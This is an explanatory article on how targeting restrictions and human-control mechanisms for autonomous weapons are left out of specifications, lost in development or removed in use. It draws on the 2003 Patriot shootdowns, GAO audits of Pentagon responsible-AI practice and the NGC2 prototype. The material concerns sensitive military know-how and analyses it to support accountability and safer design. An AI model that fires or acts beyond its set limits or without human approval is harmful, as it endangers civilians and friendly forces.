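# How targeting restrictions and control mechanisms go missing in military AI systems

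## What limits and controls should a weapon with autonomy have?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. Some sea mines release a torpedo when their sensors pick up the sound of a submarine, some guns at military bases shoot down incoming rockets with nobody aiming them, and some missiles home in on whatever enemy radar they find. Because the surroundings trigger the attack, the person who switches the weapon on does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Armed forces and manufacturers therefore restrict what these weapons may attack and give people ways to stop them. Sometimes a restriction that everyone assumed was in place is missing. It may never have been written down, engineers may have dropped it while building the weapon,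 or somebody may have switched it off in the field.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for the people who order attacks. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the capacity to select a target without human intervention distinguishes autonomous weapons from both.

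That line is harder to draw in practice. An operator may have seconds to approve a target that a program has found, and may approve every one. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues argue that if the human merely rubber-stamps targets, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

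Governments also disagree about the definition. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, observed that the American definition is based on the role of the human operator, while others, including Britain's, were based on technical sophistication. Britain at one time reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard high enough that the government could say it owned no such weapons. In September 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a working description of *lethal* autonomous weapons: systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair recorded that the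 description depends on what a weapon is capable of, whatever its designers intended. He added that a weapon still fits the description if a commander names only a category of targets and the weapon chooses among them. The case is different when the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation.

Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that definitions this broad are hard to use because they cover landmines as well as armed drones. Their second objection, which matters more here, is that a definition covering weapons that *can* select and engage targets, read strictly, excludes a weapon that has broken down. A rule based on that definition would therefore stop applying just when something had gone wrong. Their own definition adds the words "if properly functioning".

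### Targeting limits

A targeting limit restricts what a weapon may attack, where, when, how often or with what expected civilian harm. The first limit is usually on the type of target. A weapon that attacks only tanks raises fewer worries than one that attacks vehicles in general. Weapons that attack people raise the most, and the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban them outright. Limits on target type depend on sensors that detect heat, weight, speed, shape or radio emissions, and on software that compares these readings with a stored target profile. Sari gives the example of a profile for mobile rocket launchers: even if such launchers are lawful targets, the object in front of the sensor may be an ice-cream van. Boulanin and colleagues stress that even a perfect match would not be enough, because legal protection depends on what people are doing and how they are using an object, and both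 can change in a moment. For example, a soldier who surrenders gives off the same heat as before, so a heat reading alone would not show the surrender.

For this reason a profile needs limits on area and duration. The farther a weapon travels and the longer it stays active, the less the scene resembles the one its user examined before launch. Both limits also matter for estimating civilian harm. The US Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) bases that estimate partly on the civilians present in the area, and during the time, in which the weapon is expected to operate. If either limit is missing, the commander cannot determine which civilians to count. Limits on area can also include depth. A speaker at an expert meeting, whose proceedings appear in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), described the MU90, an anti-submarine torpedo that its makers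 programmed not to operate above a certain depth. States have accepted the general idea of such limits. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the experts' report says that states should limit target types, duration and the scope of operations.

A limit on the number of attacks is easy to overlook because many weapons, such as missiles, destroy themselves when they strike and so can attack only once. A reusable drone with several bombs can attack more than once, and a speaker at the ICRC meeting asked whether a given machine could attack several objectives in a row without returning to base.

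Two further limits concern civilians directly. The first excludes protected persons and objects, often through a no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools and other places that forces may not attack. Programmers can load this list into a weapon, but it covers only the places somebody has mapped. The second limit caps expected civilian harm. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and Sari reports wide agreement that current machines cannot weigh these values. People therefore have to make that judgment, or the weapon has to break off its attack whenever the judgment would be needed.

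### Control mechanisms

Control mechanisms let people supervise, stop or disable a weapon. The most demanding requires a person to approve each attack beforehand. The Sentry Tech gun, which experts described to the ICRC, detects people with its own sensors, but a remote operator decides whether to fire. An abort command lets a person call off an attack already under way. The Sea Hake torpedo trails a cable that lets its operator redirect it after launch.

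Other mechanisms work without human supervision. A time-out shuts a weapon down after a fixed period. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others remain dangerous until the battery runs out. A self-destruct device limits the damage from a miss. Rounds from the American C-RAM base-defence gun, for example, destroy themselves if they fail to hit the incoming rocket. Designers also have to decide whether a weapon that loses its radio link should return, circle, disarm itself or carry on. A participant at the ICRC meeting asked what would happen if an army mounted Trophy, a system that protects armoured vehicles by firing at incoming rockets, on an unmanned vehicle and the link was lost. The speaker replied that nobody should use it where communications were unreliable and that an operator who did would be responsible for the consequences, but did not say what the system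 itself would do.

Logging records what the weapon sensed and did. It doesn't stop the weapon from acting, but without it investigators may be unable to tell whether a limit failed or never existed.

Approval and abort depend on a working link, on enough time and on an attentive person. Boulanin and colleagues give delays between a user's decision and the weapon's response that range from milliseconds to minutes. They also cite a staffing rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe supervision of unmanned vehicles:

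N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry; the extra person is a safety officer. Under this rule, one armed drone with a single payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. A force that buys autonomous weapons to save personnel will feel some pressure to ignore the rule.

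Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a workshop of experts and concluded that no single combination of controls suits every case. Their reasoning implies that where one kind of control is weak, the others must be tighter. If an enemy can jam the communications link, for example, operators may lose the ability to supervise the weapon, so it needs narrower targets and a fail-safe that works on its own. A weapon that stays active for long periods needs a smaller area of operation and a stricter target profile. They think human supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances when the targets are people, whose legal status can change from moment to moment. It might not be necessary when the targets are objects, in a few narrow settings where no civilians can be present.

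### Where a limit can reside

A restriction such as "do not attack outside this valley" can be built into the machine or written in an order, and the difference matters a great deal.

Hardware limits are the hardest to override. A small battery caps the flight time whatever the operator wants, and a speaker at the ICRC meeting mentioned physical limitations that prevent a machine from carrying out an undesirable action. But hardware limits are crude. A battery limits flight time equally whether the target is a barracks or a school. Software can apply finer conditions on every flight, for example by permitting everything except a list of forbidden actions. However, it is easier to alter than hardware, and it covers only what its developers anticipated. The same speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom to choose its route, which might cause damage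 by driving through a village on the way.

Software can use target data (stored profiles and no-strike lists) to distinguish one radar or building from another. This data goes out of date, and for some weapons nobody can correct it. For example, the operators of the sea mines discussed at the ICRC meeting could not communicate with them once they were in place. Operators can fit limits to the occasion through settings, such as a search area drawn on a map before launch. The software enforces whatever value the operator enters, including a careless one, unless it is designed to refuse values beyond some maximum.

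Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. They can express judgements that no program can, such as "only if you expect no civilian deaths", but they direct soldiers and have no effect on a weapon already in flight. If a buyer writes a limit into a contract's technical requirements, the manufacturer has to build it into the weapon. A SIPRI briefing note carried by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, places the specification of human–machine interaction at this stage. If the contract only forbids certain uses, the remedy for a breach comes afterwards, through a lawsuit or an end to deliveries.

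Law is the broadest control on these weapons but the least direct, because its duties fall on states and on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Those duties also differ from state to state. When the experts finished their text in 2026, Turkey put on record that the word "must" in it applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. The text says less than earlier drafts did about building limits into weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

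### How a limit comes to be absent

A limit is *never specified* when the people who write the weapon's specification leave it out, through oversight or because they assume that something else will take care of it. It is *lost in development* when the specification includes it but the finished weapon lacks it or has a version that does not work. It is *removed or ineffective in use* when the weapon leaves the factory with it but someone later disables it, overrides it or uses the weapon in conditions where it has no effect. Tests that compare a weapon with its specification can expose a limit lost in development, but not one that the specification omitted, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. No factory test can show whether a user will later disable a limit.

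Designers may also deliberately leave a limit to the commander, and this is often right because the commander knows the place and conditions of the attack. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human decisions at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets by itself, follows a user-defined policy on attacking secondary targets. Leaving a limit to the commander counts as an assignment rather than an omission only if the designers do so knowingly, the commander knows about it, and the commander has the information, time and controls to apply the limit. A manual that says "the user is responsible for avoiding civilians", issued with a weapon that has no way to set a search area, gives the commander none of the information, time or controls needed.

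An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. This one hunts air-defence radars, much as the Israeli Harpy does. It circles, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile radars and dives on a match. It has six limits. After some years, its first owner sells the remaining stock to another country's force.

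| Limit | Where it resides | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Flies for two hours at most, then disarms | Hardware: battery and mechanical timer | Stays |
| Breaks off if the radar stops transmitting | Software | Stays, unless someone changes the code |
| Attacks only listed types of radar | Target data: the first owner's signal library | Vanishes; the seller wipes its library and the buyer loads another |
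| Searches only inside an area drawn before launch | Operator setting | The setting stays, the old boundary vanishes |
| Makes no attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital | Rules of engagement, with the first owner's no-strike list | Vanishes |
| Does not operate over towns | Contract between manufacturer and first owner | Vanishes, unless the resale contract repeats it |

The buyer receives a munition whose components all work but which has lost most of its targeting restrictions and controls. The buyer may replace them, and the law of war requires the buyer to take precautions in attack, but the munition will fly just as well if the buyer does neither.

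The hospital rule can go missing at different stages, and the damage from a strike would not show which. The first owner assigned the rule to commanders, who had a list of hospitals and officers to check each search area against it. When a buyer has no list, the limit is lost in use. If the manufacturer had designed the munition for export and nobody had asked what would keep it away from hospitals, the limit would never have been specified. If the specification had called for stored hospital coordinates but a programmer had dropped the feature to save memory, the limit would have been lost in development.

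Limits on a weapon with autonomy are supposed to prevent what US policy calls an *unintended engagement*. The 2012 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, defines this as a use of force that damages persons or objects the operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive's examples of causes include human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. An unintended engagement can happen even when the weapon works as built. For example, if the buyer's new signal library is too loose, the munition may dive on an airport's radar when its operators were after a missile battery. If the operators had loaded the airport's signal deliberately, the same dive might be a crime, but it would not be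 an unintended engagement.

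## How are targeting limits left out of a specification?

To explain how a munition can work as built and still dive on an airport's radar, software engineers separate two things that everyday speech runs together. A requirement is what the system must bring about or prevent in the world. A specification is what the machine itself must do, in terms its builders can implement and test. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, described the link between them in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

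S, K ⊢ R

Here S is the specification, R is the requirement, and K is knowledge about the environment, meaning what the engineers assume is true of it whether or not the machine is built. The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the one on its right. If the machine satisfies S and K is true, R must be satisfied.

K is needed because a machine can respond only to what reaches its sensors, and requirements usually concern things that sensors can't detect, such as whether a radar belongs to an enemy. Zave and Jackson therefore allow a specification to mention only events and conditions that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as a pulse arriving at an antenna, and K has to connect that pulse with an enemy radar.

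### A worked example

For a munition that hunts air-defence radars, the three statements might read:

- R: Strike only enemy air-defence radars.
- S: Attack any emitter of waveform X, and nothing else.
- K: Only the enemy's air-defence radars emit waveform X.

A waveform is the pattern of pulses a receiver uses to distinguish types of radar. S implies that anything the munition attacks emits waveform X, and K implies that anything emitting X is an enemy air-defence radar. Together they prove that anything the munition attacks is an enemy air-defence radar, as R requires.

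Suppose an airport in the search area runs a civilian radar that also uses X, perhaps because one manufacturer sold similar equipment to the airport and to the enemy's army. The munition detects X and attacks the airport, which satisfies S but violates R. The proof remains valid, but its premise K is false. The munition will still get a perfect score on a test range that contains only mock-ups of enemy radars.

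K also combines several assumptions. The first two are that only air-defence radars use X, and that all such radars within reach belong to the enemy rather than to an ally who bought the same model. K also depends on the receiver never mistaking another signal for X, and on the munition hitting the object whose signal it detected. Any of these assumptions may be true when the engineers write the specification and false a year later, for example because an airport has installed new equipment that uses X. The result is a specification gap, meaning a limit that the requirement needs and the specification lacks, even though nobody has changed the design.

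Zave and Jackson set five conditions for completing requirements engineering. The customer must confirm the requirements, somebody must check that the domain knowledge K is true, a machine must be able to carry out the specification S, the proof that S and K together satisfy the requirements must hold, and S and K must not contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. For weapons, the second condition is the hardest to meet. An enemy has reasons to make K false, for example by using decoys, and third parties such as airports may do so unknowingly.

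A targeting limit, in these terms, is an addition to S that lets engineers get by with a weaker K.

| Limit added to "attack any emitter of X" | What must now be true of the world |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody but the enemy's air defences emits X anywhere the munition can fly |
| Search only inside an area drawn before launch | Nobody else emits X inside that area |
| Also stop after two hours | Nobody else emits X inside that area during those two hours |
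| Also ignore emitters at listed civilian sites | Every civilian emitter of X in that area, during those two hours, is on the list and at the right coordinates |

A staff officer could hardly check the first assumption for a whole region, but might well be able to check the third for one valley on one afternoon. Whichever limit is used, some assumption is still needed.

A munition that was never launched would satisfy R, so buyers always have a second requirement, that the weapon destroy the radars it was bought to destroy. Each limit lets some of those radars escape, for example a mobile radar that drives out of the search area. Designers who leave a limit out may have forgotten it, or they may have decided that destroying those extra radars mattered more than preventing accidents. The finished specification doesn't show which happened unless somebody recorded the reason.

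### Why nobody writes the limit down

Aircrew used to carry much of the knowledge in K in their heads. A pilot carrying an anti-radar missile who picks up a signal from the direction of an international airport can look at the map, ask a controller or hold fire. Few manuals list every such occasion, because pilots don't need telling. When engineers hand the pilot's task to a machine, they start from the written procedures and miss the unwritten part unless they ask pilots about it. Pilots may not think to mention it, since people seldom notice the knowledge they use all the time.

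Buyers may also lack people who know what the machine cannot do. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Department of Defense. Officials at all five reported limited access to technical experts such as data scientists, and some called such experts critical for defining requirements. When responsibility is unclear, each office can also assume that another has dealt with the limit. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department often lacks clarity about "who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

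Buyers also tend to say more about what a weapon should do, such as its range and its chance of hitting, than about what it should not do. The incentives favour this, because a contractor may lose the order if its munition falls short of the promised range but faces no penalty at delivery for leaving out a restriction that nobody specified. Recent US policy probably strengthens the tendency. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, summarised in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026, set new timelines and directed the department to measure new AI capabilities by their effect on the mission. Such a measure captures a destroyed launcher but not a clinic that nobody bombed. The strategy also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If suppliers' restrictions disappear, more depends on the limits that the department writes for itself.

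Prohibitions are hard to test, too. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, advises writers to avoid the word "not", on the ground that it implies "not ever" and no finite test can verify that. The arithmetic supports the advice. Suppose that testers run n independent trials of a munition that must not attack civilian radars, and see no violation. If the true chance of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

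p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a violation, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about one in 100 attacks. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials. They can run that many in a simulator, but it contains only the radars its builders thought to include. If the builders also believed that only the enemy emits X, the simulator will contain no other source of X, and the trials won't reveal what the specification left out.

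Prohibitions should therefore be translated into testable terms rather than abandoned. "Never attack a civilian radar" belongs in the requirements (R). "Break off if the emitter lies within 500 metres of a stored coordinate" belongs in the specification (S), because a tester can quickly check it. Hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible accidents, is designed to produce such translations. If nobody does this work, the specification covers the testable capabilities, while the untestable prohibition appears only in a policy document. Where a model learns its target profile from examples, gaps in the training data can also leave out a targeting limit.

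### Buying a product before writing a requirement

In some purchases, a company builds software for an imagined customer and then demonstrates it to an agency, which buys it. S then exists before the buyer has written R, and K consists of the company's guesses about where customers will use the product.

GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had set no specific AI requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought medical software that had AI capabilities, and the General Services Administration bought a maintenance-tracking program that came with a chatbot. General Services Administration officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, not to meet a defined requirement. GAO found that agencies can get upgrades sooner this way, but that if they leave AI terms out of the contract, they risk unexpected costs and operational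 problems such as "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

The report shows that AI can enter an agency before anyone has written down what it must and must not do. It does not show that the Pentagon buys targeting software without targeting limits. Neither example is a weapon, and one is a maintenance chatbot that nobody requested. Four of the 13 acquisitions that the auditors examined in depth came from the Defense Department, and the auditors say that the sample does not represent federal purchases in general.

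Other findings suggest that the armed forces face the same pressures. Executive orders issued in 2025 directed all agencies to buy commercial products as far as possible. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The agreements used a legal form that is largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules, and GAO had earlier found that this form carries a risk of less accountability and transparency. Officials planning disaster relief used an existing contract to save time, then found that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the product after the award. A military buyer who ordered targeting software through an existing contract could have the same problem.

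None of the four agencies whose acquisitions GAO studied systematically collected lessons from them. If one office discovers that it should have required a limit on where a system may operate, the next office has no reliable way to learn of it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them largely by how they fly, and its crew either approves each launch or lets the computer launch by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

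The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Both of its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. A British board of inquiry reconstructed the engagement in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. As the Tornado descended towards its airfield, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so threatens the battery itself. The Patriot crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

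In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was "fire only on enemy missiles and aircraft". The specification (S), which covered both the computer and the crew's drill, was roughly "fire on anything that flies like an anti-radiation missile and does not answer". The domain knowledge (K) was the belief that no friendly aircraft would ever do both, but the Tornado did.

The classification criteria are the clearest specification gap in the case. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, and were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq, but the battery went to war with the generic criteria. Broad criteria can be sensible for a weapon meant for use anywhere, provided that someone in the army is responsible for narrowing them for each war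 and does so.

The board also criticised the rules of engagement, which were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. This limit was missing from the orders rather than from the machine's specification, but it mattered more because the criteria in the specification were too loose.

The identification failure combined an equipment breakdown, a lapse in preparation, and continued reliance on an assumption that people knew was unreliable. The board thought the Tornado's IFF was most likely silent because of a power failure, which the crew apparently didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two types of query. Patriot's designers and users had also assumed that friendly aircraft would answer, although experience had already contradicted this. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that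 advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's wartime record in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, that many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

The communications problems were similarly mixed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing equipment was a failure in use, since a specification cannot ensure that equipment is delivered. But the Defense Science Board found that even properly equipped batteries lacked adequate links and an adequate way to combine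 tracks from different sensors, so they could be very isolated on the battlefield. That looks like a design gap, though in the whole air-defence network rather than in the battery's own software.

The safety of the design depended on operator training, which was not part of the machine's specification. The board of inquiry reported that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. Relying on the crew to catch the computer's mistakes meant expecting them to do so in one minute, without having been trained for it.

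The second shootdown came on 2 April, when a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons, describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's computer mistakenly reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer, preparing for an attack, ordered the launchers from standby to ready, but the system was in automatic firing mode and launched two interceptors without an order to fire. The launch was a failure of control in use, because the officer did not realise that taking the launchers off standby would let the system fire automatically.

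On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired an anti-radar missile at a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. This was the same error as in the airport example, but the radar belonged to an ally and a human chose the target.

The Defense Science Board's figures show why such errors were likely. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot fire units, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a Patriot unit might have observed a friendly aircraft. Suppose a classifier mistook a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000 times, a rate that would take some 30,000 trials without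 an error to demonstrate. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine genuine ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board traced part of the problem to Patriot's largely automatic operating philosophy, which suited heavy missile attacks. In such an attack, most fast objects approaching a battery are hostile, and a crew that hesitates may die. Over Iraq, however, there were many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training. This carries a risk, since a crew that stops to check may let a real missile through, and the fast, automatic design had succeeded in all nine of its missile engagements. But the designers had weighed these risks for one kind of war, and nobody reconsidered the balance before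 the army used Patriot in a different kind.

### What the Pentagon's current projects specify

Outsiders rarely learn what the requirements for a military AI project contain. GAO gave a partial view on 14 October 2026, in its review of how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" policy. The policy rests on six tenets that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a May 2021 memorandum. One of them, requirements validation, calls for incorporating responsible AI into the department's requirements for AI systems.

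The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one project each. The projects included software that identifies targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, carried by the Arizona radio station KJZZ, four of the ten officials answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words the first result more strongly, reporting that *no* requirements matched the tenets in four cases. NPR's wording could also describe projects with only some requirements out of line, which would be a less serious failure.

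Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Unless the project really is harmless, the four deserve at least as much attention as the six, because a team that has identified no risks doesn't know what limits to write.

Ten projects are too few to show much about the whole department, which by February 2026 had counted 378 uses of AI and expected the true number to be higher. If the auditors had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects, at 95 per cent confidence. Because they did not, even that wide range is unjustified, and EconoTimes reports that GAO itself cautions against generalising from the sample. The answers are also self-reports from one official per project, collected in a survey between June and August 2025.

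Some of these omissions have innocent explanations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have decided how to monitor its system, and that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a binding department instruction. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. The tenets are also broad statements about governance, trust and staffing, and don't require teams to limit a weapon to a drawn area or keep it away from hospitals. A project could have strict targeting limits even if its requirements leave out the tenets, or follow all six and still lack a limit it needs. The survey therefore measures how carefully the department writes requirements, which is only indirect evidence about specification gaps.

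The department's working council on responsible AI, where its branches could compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered most of the survey. According to Military Times, the division that runs the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were unfinished in April. Two survey answers are more relevant to how specifications are written. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A buyer who cannot see what data a supplier used will struggle to find out what the supplier assumed about the world.

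The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department's 2022 implementation plan, by contrast, presented the responsible-AI framework as a way to remove hesitancy and move faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still takes that view, and told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. The Patriot record gives him some support, because a missile that kills a friendly crew does not help the mission.

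## How are specified limits lost before a system is fielded?

To reach the finished weapon, a written limit must pass through lawyers, procurement officials, contractors, programmers, mapmakers, testers and operators, each of whom restates it in a form that suits their own work. In the earlier invented example of a munition that hunts air-defence radars, the first owner relied on commanders to keep attacks away from hospitals. Suppose the buyer of a new model wants the munition itself to enforce a rule against attacks within 500 metres of a hospital.

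### From legal advice to operator setting

The rule protecting hospitals starts as advice from a military lawyer, who counts any place where people treat the sick and wounded as a hospital, including a tent that medics pitched yesterday. The official who turns the advice into a requirement needs something a contractor can build, and writes that the munition shall not attack a target within 500 metres of a hospital on the no-strike list. The requirement does not cover the tent, which is not on the list. The lawyer also never had to consider where to measure the 500 metres from. If the list stores one point for each hospital, in the middle of a compound 400 metres wide, the rule protects only 300 metres beyond the compound's edge.

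The main contractor then divides the work. It buys the radar receiver from one firm, whose contract sets the range at which the receiver must detect a radar, and the targeting software from another, whose contract requires it to compare the target's coordinates with the list. Both firms deliver what they promised, but neither contract sets how accurately the receiver must locate the radar. If its estimate can be wrong by 300 metres, a radar that appears to be 500 metres from a hospital may be only 200 metres away. To guarantee the distance the lawyer wanted, the software would have to break off any attack on a radar that appears to be within 800 metres of a hospital.

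A programmer may write a routine that approves an attack unless it finds a listed hospital within 500 metres. If the list fails to load, the routine finds no hospitals and approves every target. A safer routine would refuse to approve attacks without a list, but nobody specified that behaviour. Small arithmetic errors can also weaken the limit. Away from the equator, a degree of longitude covers less ground than a degree of latitude, so a programmer who treats the two as equal will overstate east-west distances. At the latitude of Baghdad, about 33 degrees north, the true east-west distance is the computed distance multiplied by cos 33°, or about 0.84. A hospital 420 metres to the east would therefore appear to be 500 metres away.

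A separate agency supplies the map data. It may have taken some positions from old maps that use a different coordinate system, which can shift a building's recorded position by 100 metres or more. It may also have left out small clinics. The software cannot detect either problem.

These errors can add up. Suppose the software places a radar 500 metres east of a listed hospital. The longitude mistake reduces the true distance to 420 metres, the receiver's error can reduce it further to 120, and the map error to 20. If all three errors point the same way, the munition attacks a radar inside the hospital compound while its software reports that the radar is far enough away.

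Testing should reveal this, but the only hospital on the test range is a small clinic close to the practice targets. The clinic keeps causing the munition to break off its attacks, which spoils the runs meant to measure its accuracy. The engineers switch off the hospital check for the trials, intending to switch it back on afterwards. The munition hits 19 of 20 targets, and the buyer accepts the tested version, which has the check switched off.

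Commanders have asked for an adjustable minimum distance from hospitals, because 500 metres is too much for some warheads and too little for others. The programmers add a box to a page on the operator's screen that accepts any number and defaults to zero, a value left over from the trials. An operator who never opens that page launches a munition with no hospital limit, although the sales brochure still lists one.

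Nobody in this case decided to permit attacks near hospitals. A record linking the original advice to the code and the test would have exposed some of the points where limits were lost, though not a mistake in the map itself. Engineers call this kind of linking traceability.

### Postponed controls and prototypes that become products

Developers usually deliver a first version with the functions that users most want and postpone the rest. Controls are easy to postpone because a demonstration can succeed without them. For example, a munition designed to attack radars has to find them in a demonstration, but its check for hospitals can wait until the second version. The postponed controls are lost if the buyer fields the first version or the money runs out before developers add them.

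The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the best-documented recent case of controls missing from a military prototype. NGC2 is a network that gives commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors access to shared data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other partners. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

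On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, warned in an internal memo that "we cannot control who sees what", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 that still needed examining. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetected access and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". He blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's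 *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The Army did not dispute that the problems had existed. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing vulnerabilities. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Army officials said they had fixed the problems immediately and that an exercise on 15 September went ahead without delay. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but Chiulli's criticisms concerned the combined system and the outside applications running on it.

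The memo is good evidence that three controls were missing in early September 2025, at least one of which existed in policy. As dev.ua notes, unlimited access contradicted the Pentagon's "zero trust" principles, under which a system checks each request for access instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. It is less clear how this control went missing, because the contract may have required it from the start, allowed it to come later, or not mentioned it. The vulnerabilities in the code are defects of a kind that most large programs contain. But the assessment of the applications was itself a control, and somebody bypassed it by running them first.

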